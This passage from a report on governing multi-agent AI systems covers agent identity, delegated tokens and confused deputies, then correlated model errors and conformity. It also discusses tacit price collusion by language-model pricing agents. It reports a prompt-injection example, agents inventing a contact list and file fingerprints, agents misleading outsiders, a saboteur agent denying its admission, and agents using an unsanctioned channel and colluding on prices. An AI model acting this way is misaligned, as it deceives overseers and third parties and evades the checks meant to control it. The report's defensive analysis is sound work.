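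An agent's identity should also lead to a named owner. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available technology, describes a recommendation from the Non-Human Identity Management Group that every identity issued to software should have a registry entry and an owner of record. The IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an early draft that is not a standard, would trace every chain of delegation back to a human responsible for the agent's actions. That person may be someone other than the owner. For example, the head of accounts payable may own an agent that fifty people use, and an investigator would want to know which of them gave the instruction.

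The principal can change with each task, so it should be recorded in the task's credentials, not in the agent's permanent record. A booking agent might work for one employee at 10:00 and another at 10:01. Some agents also alternate between their own scheduled work and users' requests. Agents in team chat channels are harder to handle because they serve several people at once, and South found no popular protocol that supports such shared use.

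Finally, credentials should expire quickly. A one-year key stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average, and a ten-minute token for about five minutes. But an agent that makes five requests a second can make 3,000 in ten minutes, enough to do a lot of damage. South therefore also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. For example, a token for one payment needs to work only once.

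### Workload identities, tokens and directories

Most of the necessary technology already exists, because companies have long had to identify programs that call other programs.

A workload identity is an identity for a running piece of software. The best-known framework is SPIFFE, and a companion system called SPIRE implements it. SPIRE checks what a program is and where it runs, then issues it a signed identity document that expires soon and renews automatically. When the agent contacts another service, each presents its document to the other. The agent therefore doesn't need a password or fixed key that someone could leave in a file. *AI Identity* describes how an agent can use its SPIFFE document, instead of another password, to get access to HashiCorp Vault, a store for passwords and keys.

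SPIFFE depends on the organisation controlling the computers its agents run on, so it suits agents inside one company but does not extend naturally to a supplier's agent on the supplier's servers. A company can also give every copy of a program the same SPIFFE name, which is convenient for ordinary software but would make the four invoice readers indistinguishable. The document also shows only which program is calling, not who asked for the task.

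A delegated access token is a small signed file that states what the agent holding it may do, at which service and until when. An authorisation server issues the token, usually under the OAuth standard. With an OAuth extension called token exchange (RFC 8693), an agent can exchange its token for a narrower one for the next step. The new token can identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. South contrasts this with impersonation, where the service can identify only the user.

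*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) distinguishes direct delegation, where a user grants specific permissions to an agent, from proxy delegation, where an intermediary service or token lets the agent act for the user. Either can be temporary, so that access ends automatically. In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* had already proposed adapting existing login standards to agents.

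Ordinary tokens often describe permissions too broadly. A typical permission is "may make payments", but a travel booking needs something closer to "may pay this airline up to £900". NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows this level of detail. Tokens can also be stolen, and many services accept a token from whoever presents it. A method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties the token to a secret that the rightful holder keeps, so a copied token is useless without that secret.

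Agent directories record which identities exist. Many companies manage employees' accounts through SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many applications. South describes an experimental extension that would add agents as a separate kind of entry, with owners and group memberships. Removing an agent from the directory would then remove its accounts elsewhere. This goes further than cancelling the agent's current token, since an agent that is still registered might obtain another. The directory could also supply part of the register.

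Vendors already sell such directories, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a similar product from Okta. In October 2025, South found that these systems worked together only to a limited extent. A company with agents on three platforms could therefore have three directories and no common identifier for an agent that works across all three platforms.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST has not yet produced a standard for agent identity or decided exactly what it will produce. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published their concept paper, which proposed a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would eventually produce a practice guide. Comments were open until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description,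 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

NIST had separately asked for information about securing AI agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose standards make up much of the existing identity systems, replied that these systems are still maturing and so provide less fine-grained control than people and agents expect.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. As Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports, it issued them with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They concern tokens in general, so an organisation can apply them to agents now. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October as the second post in the series that *Back to the Future* began. In mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,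 still had the status "Soliciting Comments" and left open whether there would be a demonstration. (SI stands for super intelligence, which the page uses where the concept paper has AI.)

The project's first phase covers only agents inside an enterprise, not agents from untrusted outside sources. This scope fits South's view that existing methods are adequate for one agent using several tools inside a single company, but not for long chains of agents or for agents that cross company boundaries. The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend also depend on agent identity standards, which they list as a gap. NIST's guide could take a long time, but a company can give its internal agents separate identities without it.

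### A travel booking, step by step

Suppose Maya, an analyst, asks her assistant to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon for under £900. The company allows her to spend up to £1,200 on a trip. The assistant doesn't book flights itself, so it delegates to a booking agent, which has to request a payment.

1. The assistant's software turns Maya's request into specific permissions: read her calendar for March, and arrange one return flight to Lisbon for up to £900. Maya sees these on her screen and confirms them.
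2. The authorisation server checks Maya's login and the assistant's workload identity. It then issues the assistant a token with those permissions.
3. The assistant reads the calendar and chooses dates. It asks the server for a narrower token for the booking agent, which doesn't need the calendar. The server compares this request with the assistant's own token, and would refuse if the assistant had asked for £1,000.
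4. The booking agent finds a flight for £640 and reserves a seat. Its token doesn't work at the payment service, so it returns to the authorisation server and exchanges the token for one that covers this payment only.
5. The payment service checks the token's signature, expiry time, amount and payee, and confirms that the caller is the booking agent. It pays the airline and marks the token as used.

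| | Assistant's token | Booking agent's token | Payment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Agent using it | Assistant, copy 7 | Booking agent, copy 3, for assistant, copy 7 | Booking agent, copy 3, for assistant, copy 7 |
| Permits | Reading Maya's March calendar; arranging one flight for up to £900 | Searching for flights on the chosen dates; reserving one for up to £900 | Paying the airline £640 for the reserved seat |
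| Works at | Calendar and authorisation server | Flight booking system and authorisation server | Payment service |
| Expires | After 1 hour | After 20 minutes | After 5 minutes or one use |

The server follows the same rule at each exchange:

new permissions = permissions in the old token ∩ permissions the next step needs ∩ permissions the receiving agent may ever have

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in all three sets. For spending limits, the smallest number applies. The booking agent may handle fares of up to £5,000, because some of its users are executives, but Maya's token allows £900 and the flight costs £640, so the payment token allows £640. Token exchange does not guarantee this by itself, so the company has to configure the authorisation server to refuse requests for wider permissions.

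Returning to the server at each step takes time. South describes two faster alternatives, the Macaroon and Biscuit token formats, which let an agent narrow its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. These tokens are harder to cancel. If Maya cancels the trip after the assistant has passed one on, the company has no obvious way to reach every copy. Even with a central server, a payment service that checks only the token will accept it until it expires. The safest way to handle payments is to check with the server immediately before the money leaves. South also mentions the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that can alert services to a cancellation in near real time.

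Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a similar chain of evidence for purchases from outside companies. It records the user's instruction in a signed "Intent Mandate" and the approval of a particular purchase in a signed "Cart Mandate". If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only when the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

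These checks don't assess whether the booking is a good one. In the earlier example of the contractor who wanted to fly to Sydney, the booking agent chose the wrong departure city. With a high enough spending limit, that ticket would have passed every check, because the tokens didn't specify a departure airport.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has permission to do something and does it for someone who doesn't. In the travel example, this could happen if the company skipped the delegation tokens and gave the booking agent a permanent credential for the payment service, with its £5,000 limit.

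Suppose Tom, a contractor, isn't allowed to book travel at the company's expense. His assistant sends the booking agent a plain message asking for a £2,300 flight to Lisbon, and the booking agent pays with its own credential, as it normally does. The payment service correctly identifies the booking agent and confirms that it is allowed to spend £2,300. Tom now has a ticket he had no right to, even though nobody stole a password or got around a login. The payment record contains only the booking agent's name.

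The payment service could refuse the booking agent's own credential and accept only tokens that name the traveller. The authorisation server would then look Tom up in the directory, find no travel permission and refuse to issue a token, so the agent could not pay, whatever Tom wrote to it. This is a stronger fix than instructing the agent to check whether each traveller may book, because Tom could claim that his manager had approved the trip and the agent might believe him.

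South gives an example that is harder to fix, although the white paper doesn't use the term "confused deputy". A chief financial officer sets up an agent to answer questions in a chat channel. The agent works with her permissions, so it can read salary data and may disclose it to channel members who have no right to see it. The token correctly identifies the user, but the agent's answer also goes to other people. To be safe, the agent would have to use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, but agents have no standard way to do this.

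Attackers can exploit confused deputies through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. A hotel's web page might contain an instruction to look up the traveller's other appointments and send them to an outside address. Maya's booking agent could not comply, because its token doesn't cover her calendar. A hidden instruction could still make it book the wrong flight for up to £900, so narrow tokens reduce the damage from prompt injection but don't eliminate it.

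### The agent's permissions or the user's

These examples don't settle whether agents in general should have their own permissions or be limited to those of the person they are helping.

Some companies limit an agent to its user's permissions. Glean makes agents that use companies' internal knowledge, and its security chief says in Okta press material published by ITWeb that these agents act for the user "with no extra privileges". This limit would have stopped Tom. It is also easy to explain to staff, because the agent can do only what they could do themselves.

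Limiting an agent to its user's permissions can still give it too much access, because most employees can reach far more than any one task requires. NIST notes that broad permissions based on job roles remain a problem even in modern systems. Someone with access to 50,000 files might open thirty in a day, but an agent could go through all of them overnight. The limit also fails when no user is present. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee over several days or weeks, arranging equipment, accounts and benefits. Access tied to a user's login session would expire long before the agent finished.

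Giving the agent its own permissions solves both problems, and the permissions can be narrower than any employee's. But to be useful to everyone it serves, a shared agent needs every permission that any of them might use, so an agent that serves ten departments may end up with wider access than anyone in the company. This makes it especially prone to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a person who isn't permitted to do it.

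By default, an agent acting for a user should be able to do only what its own role and the user's permissions both allow. Maya's booking agent worked this way. Scheduled work has no user, so the agent acts for the department that owns it, with its own permissions. It should not take requests from individual users under the identity it uses for scheduled work.

Applying both limits will sometimes block reasonable requests. For example, an employee may ask the payroll agent to correct her address but have no permission to edit payroll records. The company shouldn't give her that permission, but it can create a narrower one that lets her request a change to her own address, which the payroll agent may then carry out. Someone has to define each of these cases, which is probably most of the work. This is particularly hard for agents that choose their own methods, and Booth and colleagues ask how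 to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

Both NIST and South warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them automatically, so asking the user to approve each action is a poor substitute for limiting an agent's authority. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds. Fixed limits on the budget and the permitted campaigns would control this agent better than hundreds of approval requests. The company can then require approval only for unusual actions. It can use the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard to send these requests to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work.

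### What identity can do about collusion

Separate identities help an investigator work out which agent did what. In the order-splitting example, the records would show that the purchasing agent raised each £9,000 order, that the reviewing agent approved it, and who each agent was acting for. The company could also suspend one agent without stopping the other.

Identities also let a system enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a consequential action may not also approve it. For example, the system can refuse an approval from the agent that raised the order. It needs to compare the two agents' configurations, principals and owners as well as their identifiers. Two copies of the invoice reader, FIN-0142-1 and FIN-0142-2, have different identifiers but the same instructions, and an agent that can start copies of itself could start one to approve its own work. Two different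 agents may also be acting for the same manager.

Giving each agent an identity and limited authority works only if agents use their own credentials. NIST warns that agents may gain further access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using forgotten credentials they find. One agent might also pass its token to another. Tying the token to a secret held by the first agent prevents the second from using a copy, but the first could still make the request on the second's behalf. The record would then show that the first agent made the request, but not that it did so for the second.

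Two agents can still collude even when every identity is correct and every token is narrow. Suppose a purchasing agent may raise orders and a reviewing agent may approve or reject them. If the purchasing agent splits a £45,000 purchase into five orders of £9,000, each order passes every check. The authorisation server could keep a running total for each supplier and refuse the second order, but only if someone had anticipated order splitting. Even then, the agents might spread the orders across several suppliers. Two pricing agents at different companies can also settle on a high price using only their permission to set prices, so an identity check would not stop either of them.

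## Mapping how agents affect one another and which checks must stay independent

Organisations rarely connect their business agents on purpose, so agents mainly meet by accident in shared documents, calendars and code. In their mid-2026 consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, Reid and colleagues found no firm that linked agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol. Some customer-facing systems used more than one agent, but typically one agent passed the query and its full context to a specialist, and often only one was active at a time. (The report thanks ten people for these consultations, so this is an informed impression and not a survey.)

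In a group of n agents, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could interact, so the company where CrowdStrike counted 18,000 agents has about 162 million possible pairs. Nobody can review that many, so it is more practical to map the channels that agents share, and then look closely at the few places where the organisation depends on two agents not influencing each other.

### Drawing the map

The register's entries for shared channels are a starting point, but agents also use channels that nobody intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation shared an unsanctioned message board. The search for channels should therefore start with permissions. The list of channels should include anything that one agent can write and another can read,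 such as ticket comments, file names, log entries and spreadsheet cells. It should also include any price that one agent sets and a rival's agent can see.

The next step is to draw an interaction graph, a diagram of which agents can influence which. Each agent and channel is a point. An arrow runs from an agent to a channel if the agent writes to it, and from a channel to an agent if the agent reads from it. Giving channels their own points keeps the diagram small. For example, 200 agents that use one folder form 19,900 pairs, but connecting them to the folder takes at most 400 arrows.

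Most of the arrows come from logs. Suppose the invoice reader, FIN-0142, writes a draft entry to the ledger at 09:00, and the payment checker, FIN-0107, reads it at 09:02. This is an intended path from the reader to the checker. But the logs also show that the checker saves its reasons for rejecting payments in the finance team folder, which the invoice reader opens every morning. The two agents therefore form a loop. The reader could work out from the notes what the checker accepts, and nobody would notice this by examining either agent alone.

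Many systems log changes but not reads. Where read logs are missing, the organisation can use read permissions instead, although these will produce more arrows than really exist. The graph should also show each agent's model, instructions and main data sources, to reveal correlated behaviour between agents that have no path between them. (Some links will appear in neither logs nor permissions, and only statistical monitoring is likely to reveal them.)

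Densely connected groups of agents deserve attention even if every link in them is legitimate. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents judging a claim about spiders approaching people. Four started with the right answer, but after three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the group settled on the wrong one. One agent went from 63% confident in the right answer to 80% confident in the wrong one.

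The last step is to mark every place where the organisation relies on agents being independent. Four cases are common:

- A preparer and an approver, such as the agent that drafts a payment and the agent that releases it.
- Reviewers that vote, where the organisation treats three approvals as stronger evidence than one.
- An evaluator and the agent it evaluates, including a model that grades another agent's work or reads its logs.
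- Rival bidders, such as two suppliers' agents in the same tender.

The acceptable amount of contact depends on the case. An approver has to read what the preparer produced, but rival bidders should have no path between them until the bids have been opened.

Separation of duties is the usual safeguard for preparers and approvers. Separate identities can ensure that two different agents sign, but the approver may still depend on the preparer for its facts. Suppose an invoice arrives for 50 chairs, and the preparing agent writes a payment request with a note that the chairs were delivered. If the approving agent reads only the request and the note, its signature is not an independent check that the chairs were ordered and delivered. The approver needs to get the order from the purchasing system and the delivery record from the warehouse, and the preparer must not be able to write to either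 record.

### How a shared model weakens a check

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong when they reach the approving agent. If the approver misses 10% of the wrong ones, the errors it lets through amount to 2% × 10% = 0.2% of all payments. If it misses 60%, because it overlooks the same kinds of error as the agent that prepared the payments, they amount to 1.2%. A company that makes 10,000 payments a month would then let through 120 wrong payments a month instead of 20.

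These figures are illustrative, but one approver could easily have both miss rates. It may catch nine in ten of the errors that staff make up to test it. In use, it has to catch the preparer's own errors, and if the two agents run on the same model, those are the errors it is most likely to miss. A better test would use the preparer's real errors, collected from audits and supplier complaints. Even 20 would usually be enough to tell the two miss rates apart, since an approver would miss about 2 at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

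Good evidence shows that models share blind spots, though much of it comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the figure Reid and colleagues quote. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not miss rates and can't go into the payment calculation.

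Buying from a different supplier removes less of this agreement than buyers might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other differences, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

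Using a different model does seem to help when one agent checks another's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker could improve a model's accuracy by filtering out its bad answers. Checkers from another model family generally helped most, and models checking themselves helped least. Models tended to favour answers that resembled their own, and the better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from its own family.

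Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. When a leading model from another developer did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. However, this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another developer was no better at reviewing than the original model. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

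The benefit is smaller when several reviewers judge something that none of them produced. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this. If two reviewers miss a wrong payment with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

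If two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong payments and their errors are independent, both miss 1% of them. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. With those correlations, both reviewers would miss 4.2% of wrong payments if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. Halving one reviewer's miss rate to 5% would lower the same-family figure to 2.9%, so in this example making one reviewer more accurate helps more than choosing one from a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

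These results are compatible with Lu's. A checker that favours familiar-looking answers is dangerous when it reviews work by a similar model, but less so when the work comes from elsewhere. An organisation that can afford only one additional model should probably use it as an approver rather than as a panel member.

Large panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other. A panel of k judges is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect independent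 judges to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the same pattern appears on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 on 98.4%. Using the best model instead of a vote requires a set of cases with known answers to identify it.

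### How agents talk each other into mistakes

Agents that can see one another's answers may become less independent. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Across 12 models and nine tasks, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials on average, or 6.7% when they had to reason first. The rate without reasoning rose to 16.7% when the other participants supposedly belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they supposedly belonged to a different one. In one version of the experiment, the groups were just "Blue" and "Green".

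In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that discussion between agents caused more mistakes than it corrected in the four models they tested. Agreement among peers misled models that started with the right answer much more easily than it corrected models that started with a wrong one. Labels suggesting authority also drew models towards an answer whether or not it was right. Telling a reviewer that an opinion came from the "senior compliance agent" therefore pushes the reviewer to agree without giving it any more evidence that the opinion is right.

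Reid and colleagues list a devil's advocate, an agent that deliberately dissents, as one control. Soffer and colleagues' results give a reason to test this control before relying on it. A single correct dissenter from the majority's group made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not, the model became more likely to follow the majority, at 21.4%. Asking models to reason first removed most of these group effects, so it is a sensible default for any agent that has to see others' opinions.

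### The contact list that never existed

The invented contact list in AI Village, mentioned earlier, shows how hard a false belief can be to correct once it is in a shared file. In May and June 2025, the four agents (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4) were trying to hold an in-person event for 100 people to celebrate a story the agents had written. Each agent had its own computer and memory, and they worked for two hours a day.

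According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had already invented a budget and a phone before it invented the list of 93 people. When o3 asked Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took the request as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The file gave the list a name and a location, and the four-day search for its contents began.

Their memories made the belief harder to correct. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents in the Village regularly condense their recent history into notes that keep the conclusions but tend to lose the doubts. An agent that has read and discussed a claim can then start its next session treating the claim as fact. According to the timeline in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, whose summary a language model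 wrote, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there.

During the search, Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but its version listed the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets. An organiser told the agents that the sign-up responses they thought they had lost had never existed. The organiser said one agent had probably made them up before all the agents recorded them in memory.

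Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says this took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents ran for two hours a day, so that was all the time they had in those four days. AI Digest reports that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, but Reid and colleagues write that a person had to step in. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests. The organisers later removed o3 after months of similar inventions. Tekofsky notes that newer models did much better, so the case shows that such failures can happen but doesn't show how common they are.

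This was not collusion, because the agents broke no rule, defeated no check and wasted only the organisers' time. An interaction graph would not show the difference, since a path from one agent through a file to three others looks the same whether the file contains a mistake or a scheme. To tell which it is, someone has to read the file and work out who gains from it.

Another Village case is harder to classify. Kozobarich describes how the charity Heifer International politely rejected agents promoting a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it. This is closer to collusion as defined by its effects, because the agents misled outsiders and kept the claim going through their shared notes, although each agent may have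 believed the notes.

### Remedies and their limits

Using different models is the obvious remedy for shared blind spots, but the Village's agents came from three companies and all believed in the list. The extra cost is easiest to justify where one agent approves another's work, provided the second model is about as capable as the first. (Whether mixed models also stop competing agents from settling on high prices is a separate question.)

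A fixed message format replaces free text with required fields. An insurer's intake agent might have to pass on a claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and list of documents, and software would reject any message with a missing field. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most effective technical measures. A fixed format is probably most useful at the start of a process. They cite a study by Barrak of planner, executor and critic agents, in which a flawed initial plan was the biggest predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

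However, a format can ensure only that a field is filled in, not that the entry is true. If the Village had used one, o3 could still have entered 93 as the number of contacts. To catch the error, the format would also have had to require a link to the list, and software would have had to open the file and count the rows.

In blind voting, each reviewer records its answer before it can see anyone else's, which prevents conformity as long as the answers are hidden. If the first reviewer leaves a comment on a ticket that the second one opens, the vote isn't blind, and the interaction graph should show the path between them. Blind voting has no effect on shared blind spots. Kohli's nine judges answered separately and were still worth only about two votes.

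Recording the origin of every shared file would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a genuine export. The record should include who created the file, when, and from what source. The file system has to write this record, because an agent that reports fingerprints for missing files could also invent a source.

Even accurate records don't help if agents disregard them. In a game that Kozobarich describes, one Village agent admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group began to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. It is therefore safer to have software act on a file's origin than to ask agents to consider it. For example, the payment system could refuse any payment whose only supporting documents came from other agents.

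For the most important checks, the best second opinion may come from a simple program rather than a language model. A program can compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. It won't share a model's blind spots, and its result won't change because most agents disagree with it. It can't judge unusual cases, such as a partial delivery with a negotiated discount, so those still need a person or a capable model that had no part in preparing the payment.

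## How competing agents settle on high prices without being told to

Pricing is the standard example of tacit collusion, and researchers have tested it with language-model agents in many simulated markets. The agents have repeatedly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Results differ on how easily this collusion breaks down, and some of the high prices look more like mistakes than coordination.

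### When high prices can last

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles and each sets its price once a week. If both keep their prices high, each makes a profit of C = 150 a week. Under normal competition, each makes N = 100. A shop that undercuts while its rival's price is still high takes most of the customers and makes D = 200 that week. If the shops competed for only one week, both would undercut. Over many weeks, each has to consider how the other will respond.

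In the simplest case, each shop keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and then charges the competitive price for good. Whether undercutting pays depends on δ, the weight a shop gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. With δ = 0.9, £100 next week counts as £90 now. Keeping the price high forever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

and undercutting now is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

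High prices can last if keeping them is worth at least as much as undercutting. Multiplying both amounts by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For the two shops, this is (200 − 150) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. With δ = 0.8, keeping the price high is worth 750 and undercutting is worth 600, so a shop would keep the price high. With δ = 0.3, keeping the price high is worth about 214 and undercutting about 243, so a shop would undercut.

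Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this condition to predict what should make collusion harder. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to end the high prices. A higher target price raises the threshold, because undercutting then pays more. Poor information raises it too. If a rival detects a price cut only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

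δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

If undercutting has a 50% chance of being detected, the shops' threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Adding sellers also makes undercutting more tempting, since there are more rivals to take customers from. In the simulated market used in most of the pricing experiments below, sustaining the full monopoly price requires a δ of about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.56 with four.

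A firm that expects to stay in business can easily meet these thresholds. If it values next year's profit at 90% of this year's and changes its prices daily, its δ is 0.9997. But the condition shows only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Competitive prices can also last, whatever the value of δ. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which outcome a particular set of pricing programs will reach, so researchers have to run the programs to find out.

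### The first experiments

In 2020, Calvano and co-authors studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps updating its estimate of how profitable each one is in each situation. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price, much as sustaining high prices in a repeated game requires. However, Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use it to set prices.

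Language models avoid the training problem because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same market. Each agent was told its costs and could see past prices and its own sales, but it was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer. It also kept notes from one period to the next. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes that study's main experiment as 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two prompts, all with GPT-4.

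Both prompts asked for the highest long-run profit. One also emphasised protecting profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price can increase the quantity sold. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the profitability prompt, which brought total profits close to what a monopolist would earn. A manager would probably see nothing wrong with either prompt.

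To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes from other runs about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. After a rival cut its price, the agents also tended to charge less for several periods, a pattern that gradually faded. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results still hold with GPT-5.2, a more capable model.

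Garra repeated the experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker result. With the profitability prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentioned lower prices, only 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below the competitive level. Adding the mention of lower prices removed most of the effect in this model, but not in GPT-4.

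### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested their predictions with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods and stated δ in the prompt. Two agents with δ = 0.95 settled at an average of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47 and not far below the monopoly price of about $1.92. Two agents with δ = 0 settled at $1.47. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one reduced the rise to 10%. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%.

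Collusion also weakened when the rival was a different kind of program. When a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled. They ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one had almost no effect on collusion. Prices ended 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead.

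Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures need some correction because they are all measured against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table shows each rise recalculated against the competitive price for that number of sellers, using the same demand formula.

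| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, so the last row uses the average of the lowest final prices. The recalculated figures still suggest that collusion gets harder beyond three sellers, but much less than the published ones do. The three-seller result is also less odd than it looks, because $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. (It is a round number too, which may have helped the agents find it.)

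Bichler and colleagues varied what the agents could see and how they set prices. Agents that set one price each period, using a full history that included their rival's prices, ended near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the rise above the competitive level, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Asking agents for a range of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, made little difference by itself. When agents saw a summary without rival prices and set new probabilities only every 50 periods, prices rose 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

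In a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every sale, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both agents had full histories and set a price every period, compared with 95% when both worked from summaries and updated their prices only occasionally.

Hiding prices from one agent doesn't help as much if its rival can still see them. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices noticed that it kept making sales at high prices, and it followed the better-informed agent in raising them. Prices were lower than in a run where both agents could see everything, but still about twice the competitive level. The agent with less information earned 71% of the profit in the final 100 periods. Having more sellers doesn't always prevent high prices either. In another run, four agents with full histories all charged the maximum price from period 74 onwards. These are single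 runs, so they show only what can happen.

### Whether mixing models helps

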